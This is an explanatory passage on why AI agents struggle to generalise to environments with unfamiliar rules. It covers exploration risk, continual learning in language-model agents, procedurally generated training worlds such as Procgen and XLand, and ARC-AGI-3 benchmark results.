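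The question was still open in 2026. In July, Zhao cited DomainBed and a later benchmark, WILDS, as evidence that the choice of model, the coverage of the data and equal effort in tuning can matter as much as the algorithm. He also warned that a benchmark can be badly designed for this purpose if models that score better in training also tend to score better in the new environments. Such a benchmark may contain few harmful spurious features, so a method that removes them has little to gain. If a special method only ties with plain training there, it may still help where spurious features do cause harm, but the result gives developers no reason to rely on it.

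### Agents with incomplete knowledge of the rules

Agents face the same ambiguity about the effects of their actions, and sometimes about which goal their training rewarded. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), by Dibya Ghosh and colleagues, proves that this ambiguity makes a task partially observed even when the agent sees the complete state of every environment. Such an agent needs no memory to act optimally in any one environment. But if it has trained in only a few, several sets of rules remain possible for a new one, and which set is true is hidden from the agent.

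Suppose the delivery robot reaches a new hospital where a green door and a blue door stand side by side, and only one of them opens. The robot sees both doors perfectly. Given its training, there is a 60% chance that the green door opens and a 40% chance that the blue one does. Each attempt takes a minute.

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Always try the green door | Gets through 60% of the time, otherwise stays there forever |
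| Choose at random each time, green with probability 0.55 | About 2.0 attempts on average |
| Try green, then blue if green is locked | 1.4 attempts on average |

In a hospital whose rules the robot knows, the best policy is always to try the correct door. In the new hospital, always trying the same door can fail every time. Choosing at random is better, and remembering the first attempt is better still. Training that rewards only success in familiar hospitals gives the robot no reason to learn either habit, because it already knows which door opens there.

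The agents in ForkWorld, by contrast, had trained with both versions of their controls. In the hospital example, the uncertainty comes from limited training, and training in more hospitals with coloured doors could remove it.

### When similar environments are still hard to learn together

Training in more environments helps only if the agent can find a policy that works in all of them. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021), Dhruv Malik and colleagues studied how much experience this takes. They considered environments with very similar transitions and rewards, in which the same policy is optimal. They also let the agent try any action in any state it chose, which is much easier than having to reach that state first.

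In the worst case, an agent provably needs exponentially many trials to find a policy that generalises, even if each environment is easy to solve separately. This is because an environment may have many good policies, and the ones that are easy to find may not work elsewhere.

A simplified case shows how this could happen. Suppose each hospital has its own shortcut to the laboratory, which a robot can find quickly but which is a dead end in every other hospital. One sequence of 30 left or right turns leads to the laboratory in all of them, but the robot must get every turn right, and when it fails it gets no sign of which turn was wrong. There are 2³⁰ possible sequences, about a billion, so the robot could learn a perfect route in any one hospital within minutes and still have almost no chance of finding the shared one. Malik and colleagues' environments are more alike than these hospitals,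 which makes their result more surprising.

They also proved that an agent can learn to generalise efficiently if the environments meet a stricter similarity condition, which they call strong proximity.

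## Why can the agent not simply learn each new environment on arrival?

If training doesn't settle how an agent should act in a new environment, the agent could learn this on arrival by trying things and keeping what works. The delivery robot did this when it tried the green door and then the blue one. Such adaptation removes many shift failures, but it works only if the agent survives its mistakes, gets feedback often enough to learn from, and learns things that stay true long enough to be useful.

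### Where an agent keeps what it learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do professional work, describes learning as an update to two things, the network's weights θ and a persistent state s stored outside them:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, experience).

An agent built on a language model can keep a lesson in three places. The first is the model's weights. A lesson stored there affects every later answer, and the agent doesn't have to look it up. But the same weights hold everything else the network has learned, so an update can damage other abilities. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) explain in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. When they have a lot of new data, they usually discard the old network and train another on the old and new data, which can cost millions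 of dollars.

The second place is the context window, the text a model can read at one time. It holds a full record of the agent's instructions, actions and results, which the model can use immediately. The agent loses this record when the session ends, and may have to shorten it sooner if the window fills up.

The third is external memory, such as notes, past cases or reusable procedures that the agent saves and later reads back into its context. These records survive the session, but they contain only what the agent wrote down, and they help only if the agent finds the right one at the right time.

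### Two doors

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. In environment L, the left door leads to a job that pays 1 point a day for ever, and the right door leads to a shaft where the robot earns nothing and can never leave. In environment R, the doors are reversed. The robot cannot observe any difference between the two environments before it chooses. If each day's reward counts for 0.1% less than the previous day's, a point a day for ever is worth 1,000 points.

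| Policy | Value in L | Value in R | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always go right | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Toss a coin | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Never choose | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

A robot that goes left with probability p earns 1,000p on average in L and 1,000(1 − p) in R. These add up to 1,000, so in at least one of the environments it loses half or more of what it could have earned. Neither more intelligence nor a better memory would help, because the robot's memories are identical in both environments until it is too late to choose differently.

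Now suppose the wrong door leads to an empty room, and the robot can come back the next day. "Try left, then right" earns 1,000 points in L and 999 in R, so the worst regret falls from 500 to 1. A window in the door would help just as much if looking through it took a day. Adaptation therefore works well when mistakes are reversible or when the agent has a safe way to find out more.

Knowledge from training can also help, but only on average. If the left door is safe in 99 buildings out of 100, a robot that always goes left earns an average of 990 points but still loses everything in the building where the left door is unsafe. As with Legg and Hutter's two banknote games, no policy is safe in both L and R.

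### Exploration and ruin

Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out shafts by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption and studied agents that eventually become optimal in every computable environment. Here, becoming optimal means that the gap between an agent's expected future reward and the best it could get from its current position shrinks to zero. As with BayesExp, a robot at the bottom of the shaft can still meet this standard.

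Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any event, including the agent's destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that after some point the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause it. They call the second outcome incapacitation when the event is the agent's destruction. An autopilot with no way to crash a plane, for example, would have little control over it.

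The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything, again and again:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan seven times and then never again, although it keeps having the opportunity.
2. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth attempt, and then gives the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent would observe the same things in that environment, so it would never make the eighth attempt there either. It would fall short of the optimum for ever, which contradicts the assumption that it becomes optimal in every computable environment.
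4. The agent must therefore repeat every plan without end. If one of those plans destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, 500 attempts leave a chance of about 0.7%.

The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that, even without this assumption, all the agents then known to meet the standard end up destroyed or incapacitated.

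The result does not establish how soon the ruin comes, and it applies only to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An agent that already knows enough physics can dismiss the idea without jumping, but it needs that knowledge before it has to decide whether to jump.

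An agent can also stop exploring, as AIXI sometimes does, but it may then miss out on better rewards permanently. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never starts to give a reward. At the beginning, one try is worthwhile, since it raises the expected value from 0.50 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only about 1%, and another try is not worth the lost reward. If the action starts to give 1 at step 200, the agent will get half the reward it could have had for the rest of its existence. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to give up exploring, given the danger, and propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

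### When feedback is rare

Exploration can be too slow even where nothing can destroy the agent. Agents commonly take a random action with a small probability and the best-known action otherwise, and lower that probability over time. Suppose the probability is 1/t at step t, and a useful opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, even if the agent runs for ever, and there is a 29% chance that it never takes a random action at any of them. Cohen and colleagues give a similar example and note that an agent that lowers the probability more slowly will still miss rarer events.

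Rare failures are just as hard to learn about. Suppose the delivery robot needs to be 95% confident that a new lift damages fewer than 1 in 1,000 blood samples. That would take about 3,000 trips without any damage, or five months at 20 trips a day, and the robot could only discover a higher damage rate by damaging samples.

### When the environment changes

More experience can make an agent slower to notice a change. Suppose the robot has taken the lift 100 times, at 2 minutes a trip, and the lift then becomes so busy that each trip takes 30 minutes, while the corridor takes 6. If the robot compares the corridor with its average time by lift, it will make 17 slow trips before it switches, each with a regret of 24 points. A robot that averages only its last five lift trips switches after one slow trip. But it also switches after a single unlucky delay, and because it then stops using the lift,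 it never learns that the lift is quick again.

The right length of memory depends on how often the environment changes, which the robot may not know. It cannot learn this from past data either if the changes involve the Knightian uncertainty that Samothrakis and colleagues describe. To test how agents cope with such changes, they suggest training an agent on chess and its variants and then having it play poker or backgammon after only 5 to 10 demonstration games, without a model of the rules.

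### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

An agent that stores its lessons in its weights has two further problems. The first is catastrophic forgetting, a large drop in performance on old tasks after a network learns new ones. It occurs because new training changes weights that the old tasks also depend on, and researchers first described it in 1989. The second is loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn.

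Dohare and colleagues measured the second problem with photographs from ImageNet. They paired its 1,000 classes to make about half a million tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new images of the same two classes, and then moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse.

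The second experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but this advantage disappeared after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain the decline, because the network kept training on the old classes.

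The third experiment is closest to the case of an agent that meets a series of new environments. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. The ant walked well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the units in its network had become inactive.

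Two remedies worked in these experiments. A penalty on large weights kept the ImageNet networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation, the researchers' own method, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units at each step. Both remedies largely preserved the ant's ability to adapt to new friction. Neural networks therefore do not inevitably lose plasticity. However, Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have required many training runs costing millions of dollars each.

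Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the study, has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He is a founder describing his own approach, so the claim needs independent evidence at the scale of a language model. Many other researchers have avoided the problem by keeping the main network fixed. They either train a small set of extra weights for each new task or store the lessons outside the network.

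### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton also have a more general reason for wanting agents to keep learning. Their big world hypothesis, which Javed presented in a 2023 talk at the University of Alberta, is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), such an agent cannot represent the best policy or the value of each situation, so it has to use approximations and keep updating them.

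Continuing to learn can matter even in a world that never changes. Suppose a hospital has 100 wards, each with ten doors that have their own codes, and a robot can remember only ten codes. It works in a different ward each week and goes through a door 200 times. If it learns only one ward's codes, it will know the codes it needs in one week out of 100. If it instead forgets the old codes at each move to make room for the new ward's, it has to look up ten codes a week and knows the code the other 95% of the time.

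Jeen reports Javed and Sutton's argument that bigger computers do not solve this problem, because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in more detail, so there is more to represent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) presents a setting in which an agent is limited however large it is, because it is part of the environment.

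Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different models converge on the same representation of reality as they improve. If so, training on enough simulated worlds could eventually produce an agent that needs no further learning in the real one. Jeen treats the two hypotheses as possible futures that call for different research. He thinks most people would agree that the big world hypothesis holds for most real problems today. If it continues to hold, an agent will always have to do some learning after it is deployed, however much training it has had.

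### Continual learning in language-model agents

Several groups tested in 2026 how well language-model agents learn on the job, in each case with the model's weights fixed. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave agents series of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, which tests how an agent picks up skills within a single unfamiliar environment, their benchmark compares an agent that keeps its experience with the same agent starting afresh on every problem:

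gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

The best system had a gain of 25.4%, which means that experience gave it about a quarter of the possible improvement. For example, an agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has improved by 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a gain of 25%.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
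|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

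Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, though, Mem0 did as well as plain context, whose result had a margin of error of about 9 points.

In one of the tasks, old experience can mislead the agent. The agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing conventions, such as electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database's tables get new names and some columns get new formats. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.4 with its whole history in context gained almost nothing on the first problem after such a change. Nearly all of its gain came later, once it had feedback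 from the new conditions.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent benefits. It arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and healthcare, so that later tasks could reuse skills from earlier ones. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents that worked through the tasks in order, with feedback, did better than agents that started afresh on each task. Writing the skills down made little difference. Averaged over two models and three fields, agents that started afresh scored 0.47 out of 1, and agents that kept their experience scored 0.57 with or without a library of written skills. GPT-4o, the weakest model, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less.

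In *Continual Learning Exam*, experts wrote 120 tasks with five levels each, and an agent had to pass each level to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt. The median pass rate across the 17 systems fell from 62.5% at the first level to 8.3% at the fifth. But the fifth figure counts only agents that passed all five levels, and an agent with a constant 62.5% chance at each level would finish only 9.5% of the tasks, so the fall is not clear evidence of poor learning. The benchmark also does not compare these agents with ones that start afresh, so its scores do not separate what agents learned from what they could already do.

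*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their experience with agents that started afresh on machine learning research problems, such as forecasting traffic or finding a formula that fits some data. Five agents were tested, with 30 minutes for each problem. All five found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, keeping experience gave them an average lead of 24 points out of 100, but by the end the lead was only 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6's final solutions improved by 7.6 points, while those of the other four agents changed by less than 1 point in either direction. Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little.

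The early lead came mainly from a faster or better first solution, and the agents did not become better at improving it afterwards. A better start is still valuable in a new environment, where an agent's first attempts may be the dangerous ones. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues gave agents written lessons from either related or unrelated problems. Both kinds improved the final results of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts. Some agents also applied an old lesson too broadly and limited their search to approaches that did not suit the new problem.

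## Does training on many varied environments close the gap?

Developers can generate many environments, train one agent on all of them, and test it on others they held back. If the training environments are varied enough, a new one may differ from them no more than they differ from one another. This training works well when the new environments come from the same generator as the old ones. There is much less evidence about environments that differ in rules the developers did not think to vary.

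### How developers generate environments

The simplest method is domain randomisation, which roboticists use to move a policy from a simulator to a real machine. It has four steps:

1. List the properties of the simulator that may not match reality, such as friction, weight or lighting.
2. Choose a range for each property.
3. Draw new values from these ranges at the start of every episode, and train one policy on all the episodes.
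4. Run the policy on the real robot without changing it.

If the delivery robot trains with lift trips that take from 2 to 40 minutes, "always take the lift" is no longer a good policy. Training favours something like "take the corridor if the lift has not come within 3 minutes".

Procedural generation goes further by using a program to turn a random number into a whole level, including the layout, the objects and their starting positions. An automatic curriculum then selects which levels to train on, based on what the agent can already do.

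In a learned simulator, a neural network replaces the hand-written program. At each step, the network predicts what the agent's action will do and what the agent will then see. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025), for example, turns a text prompt into a world that an agent can act in.

### CoinRun and Procgen

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels with no further training. Every agent had the same amount of practice, so only the variety of the levels changed.

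| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 |

Network size and training methods also mattered, along with the number of levels. A smaller network solved only 87.6% of new levels after training on 16,000. With 500 training levels, covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, a technique close to domain randomisation, improved generalisation. Replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones improved it even more.

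In a second game, the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the squares around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, it solved 99.2% of them but 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

In these experiments a level is one training example, as an X-ray is in the standard theory of learning. The training and test levels come from the same distribution, so training on more levels narrows the gap between the two scores. Each test level is new, but jumping works as before and obstacles still kill the agent. An agent also cannot learn from more levels about anything that stays the same in all of them. The coin is always at the far right, so even a million levels would not distinguish "get the coin" from "run to the right".

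*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen, including CoinRun, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, scores on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough. The researchers suggest that a large set contains enough easy levels to prepare the agent for the hard ones.

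They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as many older game benchmarks effectively do. The agents learned to get through the first several levels, which looked like progress, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

The number of training levels an agent needs depends on how much the levels vary. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 levels were enough in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, compared with over 10,000 in Procgen. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that standard algorithms leave a significant gap in all the Procgen games when training sets are limited.

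Results are less reassuring when the test levels come from a different source than the training levels. Justesen, Torrado and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on generated levels of four games. Whether the agents could then play human-designed levels, which had the same rules but a different distribution, depended strongly on which generator had made the training levels. The team describes matching generated levels to human-designed ones as an open challenge, and considers pure randomisation insufficient for transferring robots trained in simulation to the real world.

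### XLand and AdA

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind built XLand, which varies much more than the levels of a game. Each task combines a three-dimensional world, a game and sometimes other players. A game gives every player a goal made from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. A world of 9 by 9 tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts, and there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

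Most tasks drawn at random from such a space are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The curriculum therefore tries out each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acts at random. It keeps the task only if it passes three tests, given here with the paper's example settings (scores run from 0 to 900):

- the agent never scores above 450, so it still has something to learn;
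- the agent beats the random policy by at least 2 points every time, so it has made a start;
- the random policy averages less than 5 points, so the reward does not come by luck.

The thresholds also change during training. DeepMind trained a population of agents, each with its own thresholds, and replaced weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones. It repeated this for five generations, each starting by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Early generations also practised satisfying a goal and then undoing it, which made them explore. In one comparison, agents trained with both this exercise and the curriculum earned some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents trained with neither learned nothing useful.

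The final agent earned some reward in 95% of 11,746 new tasks, including every task that people could solve. This is a low standard, because meeting the goal for one of the 900 time steps is enough. A stricter measure compared the agent with the best combination of agents that DeepMind had trained. The agent reached at least 82% of that reference score in nine games out of ten. This still doesn't measure regret, because the best possible policy might do far better than any of DeepMind's agents.

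The 42 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, do allow an estimate of regret. The agent averaged 585 points on them and no policy can earn more than 900, so its average regret was at most 315.

XLand mostly tested the agent on new instances under known rules. The layouts and goals were new, but the agent was told its goal, and the controls, gadgets and physics never changed. The other players are a partial exception, because most of them were new to the agent and, as Stooke and colleagues point out, one player can treat the others' behaviour as part of the rules for how the world responds.

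DeepMind's next agent, AdA (2023), was tested on something closer to new rules. Each task had its own rules for what happens when objects touch, some of them hidden. AdA had several attempts at each task to work out the rules by experiment, using its memory while its weights stayed fixed. But the developers had written the whole family of rules, so the test tasks combined kinds of rule that AdA had trained on. Lehman and colleagues call results like these impressive, but note that most of them stay within a fixed class of environments and involve fairly short tasks.

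### Generated environments for language-model agents

For a language-model agent, an environment may be a set of software tools and the rules by which they respond. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that these rules are what developers most need to vary. They distinguish three ways to give an agent more practice, which a hospital's appointment software can illustrate:

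| What developers add | Example |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, or records of attempts | More recordings of an agent booking appointments |
| Tasks | Requests to move or cancel an appointment in the same software |
| Environments | Different software, in which a cancellation needs a second confirmation and errors appear as codes |

The first two can make an agent very good at using one hospital's software. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the third prepares it for software that works differently. They also argue that the performance of today's agents often collapses when the rules change.

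They apply the distinction to recent projects. TaskCraft generates new goals for agents that use a fixed set of tools, so they class it as adding tasks. EnvScaler writes programs that create new tools with new rules, and AutoEnv generates worlds with different rules and scoring, so both add environments. They class InfiniteWeb as adding tasks despite its name, because they think agents must be able to reuse a new environment under its own rules. An environment doesn't meet that standard if its makers have checked only the steps that particular tasks need.

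They also propose counting two environments as different only if an agent has some way of probing both that can produce different records. Rewriting the appointment software in another programming language, with identical responses, would therefore add nothing to the agent's training. The boundary between tasks and environments still depends partly on how they are described. For example, a new maze is a new starting condition if the walls are part of the state, but a new set of rules if the walls determine where each move leads.

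Developers can test whether an environment written in code has consistent rules and correct scores, replay it exactly, and change one rule while keeping the rest. A language model can add detail such as names, documents and web pages. Learned simulators such as Genie 3 can cover more kinds of world but are harder to control and verify. Their small errors also add up. If a simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets 100 steps in a row right only 37% of the time. An agent may then learn rules that hold only in the simulator.

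To measure how much an agent depends on its home environment, Zhang and colleagues average the absolute differences between its score there and its score in each other environment. If an agent scores 0.8 at home, and 1.0 and 0.6 in two other environments, the differences average zero when their signs are kept, but 0.2 on this measure. Like the generalisation gap, the measure does not account for some environments being harder than others. Zhang and colleagues also suggest scoring an agent after a fixed number of steps in each new environment, which would reward it for adapting.

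Zhang and colleagues argue for a position and do not measure how much transfer to new rules this training produces. They also present three objections. If an agent will always work with the same software, adding tasks may bring most of the benefit. Agents may learn more from a few carefully designed environments than from thousands of generated ones with unreliable scores. They may also learn quirks of synthetic environments that do not exist on real platforms. Zhang and colleagues accept much of this, and claim only that varied rules matter when an agent has to cope with rule changes.

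### Variations that nobody anticipated

In all these methods, someone must decide what varies, or build or train a generator that decides. Lehman and colleagues call the general strategy "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect varied problems, add the situations they expect to arise later, train one policy until it stops improving, and release it into a world that keeps changing.

Randomising the lift's journey time between 2 and 40 minutes does not cover other kinds of change. Suppose a hospital is renovated and its lift, still quick, now opens onto a different wing. The robot's rule is to take any lift that comes within 3 minutes, so it rides to the wrong place. The developers could add this change to the simulator, but only after someone had thought of it.

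This is a case of Knightian uncertainty. Lehman and colleagues cite an example from economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have stated the probability that someone would invent it, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it.

They also doubt that a neural network will fill the gaps sensibly. In their example, an agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap, and then finds an unknown species whose measurements resemble those of edible kinds. The network may class it as food, but a sensible agent would leave it alone, since the species is new and a mistake could be fatal.

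Training can even widen the gap by removing slack that seemed useless. Under normal conditions, an aeroplane saves a little by carrying only enough fuel to reach its destination. Extra fuel gives it more options when something unexpected happens, but a policy trained only on normal flights would learn not to carry it.

Training an agent to adapt does not remove the problem either. If the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the best agent only has to identify which familiar kind of task it faces and apply a solution it already knows. That training does not reward learning to solve unfamiliar kinds of problems.

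### Diversify-and-filter

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with "diversify-and-filter", the strategy they see in evolution, market competition and science. Many different solutions exist at once, new ones keep appearing, and unforeseen problems eliminate those that cannot cope. In evolution, each organism's way of life is a kind of bet on the future. Organisms are part of one another's surroundings, so every new adaptation creates new problems for other species. The process has no final test and can change anything about an organism, including how it learns.

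One of their examples is the zebra mussel, which reached the North American Great Lakes from Europe in the late 1980s in the ballast tanks of ships. The mussels spread rapidly and clogged water pipes, although nothing had prepared them for those lakes in particular.

We notice zebra mussels because they thrived and clogged pipes, though, and we would probably not have noticed a species that died on arrival. Past success is also weak evidence that a species will survive the next unexpected change. Trilobites, for example, died out after lasting more than 200 million years.

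Diversity protects a population better than it protects each member. Suppose a hospital owns ten robots with different policies, and each policy has an independent 30% chance of coping with some unforeseen change. The chance that at least one copes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. With ten copies of a single policy, the chance is 30%, because all of them succeed or fail together. But in both cases seven robots out of ten fail on average. Diversity helps the hospital keep some deliveries going, and the hospital may learn which policy to copy, but it rules out the other policies only by seeing them fail under the change.

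The filtering could take place in simulation, where failures do little harm. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different policies on ordinary situations, then eliminating some with unusual test cases written by people or language models. They also suggest letting agents create new problems for one another. If people or language models write the tests, someone still has to anticipate the problems, as the researchers acknowledge for training on imagined scenarios. Problems that agents invent may be more surprising, but they must resemble real-world problems to be useful. The researchers knew of no one who had used such open-ended methods to address Knightian uncertainty directly.

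### Is breadth enough?

Defenders of scale can reply that developers do not need to foresee each new situation if training covers its parts. A self-driving car that has never encountered an electric board has still encountered standing people and objects moving at the speed of a bicycle. The XLand agent had never played capture the flag, but it had practised finding, carrying and placing objects. Language models give useful answers to many questions that their developers had not thought of.

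Lehman and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that very broad data and large networks capture an impressive range of behaviour, and that "business-as-usual" situations may not require a special ability to deal with the unknown. They also describe the failures of current models as a moving target, so their 2025 paper's examples of fragility are weak evidence about later systems.

Covering most situations is a lower standard than achieving low regret in every environment. Whether training on many varied environments is enough therefore depends on how much harm the remaining failures do and how fast the failure rate falls.

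An experiment like CoinRun's could measure how fast regret falls as training becomes more varied. Researchers would train agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sets of rules, with the same total amount of practice, and give each agent two tests. One would use new rules from the training generator. The other would use rules written by people who had never seen that generator, much as benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 test agents on unfamiliar games. If regret fell towards zero on both tests, broad training would work as its defenders claim. If it fell on the first but levelled off on the second, Lehman and colleagues would be right about the limits of anticipation. Researchers could also train a varied population of agents with the same resources to see whether diversify-and-filter does better.

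Such tests are harder to interpret for language models, because their training data is so broad that researchers may not know what is new to a model. Lehman and colleagues suggest training models on data in the order people produced it. Researchers could then stop training at a certain year and test the model on technologies and customs that appeared later.

Even a perfect test score would leave some uncertainty, because the rules in the test may not be a fair sample of those the agent will meet in use. Nobody can draw a fair sample if some of those rules do not exist yet.

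## How far do current systems generalise?

On the best-known test of learning unfamiliar rules, the top AI score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The September score was 99.9% when the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Results for robots, video games and other reasoning tasks are more mixed. To interpret any of these scores, we need to know what was new to the system, because a new level is a much smaller change than a new rule or a new kind of task.

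### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built them and explains their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In one game described in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player carries a symbol and has to rotate it to match a target before running out of energy. Players also have to discover that each refuelling station works only once.

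The designers wanted the games to be new to people as well as to machines, so they left out words, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things pursue goals. The designers also checked that the games differed enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

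Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and mostly based on different mechanics. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games. The rules and goals of these games are therefore new to a model, but the format may be familiar, because every game uses the same kind of grid and controls, waits for the player to move, follows fixed rules without chance, and starts with an easy level and gets harder.

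Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not imply that a typical person would finish them all.

Scores depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, its score for that level is

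(h / a)²,

with a limit on the extra credit for beating people. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. Suppose a system matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%, although it completed three levels out of five.

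Like regret, this score compares a system with a benchmark for the same environment. But the benchmark is a competent person on a first attempt, who also has to use actions to explore, and the best possible policy would often do better. The score does not count reasoning or calculation between moves.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
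| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

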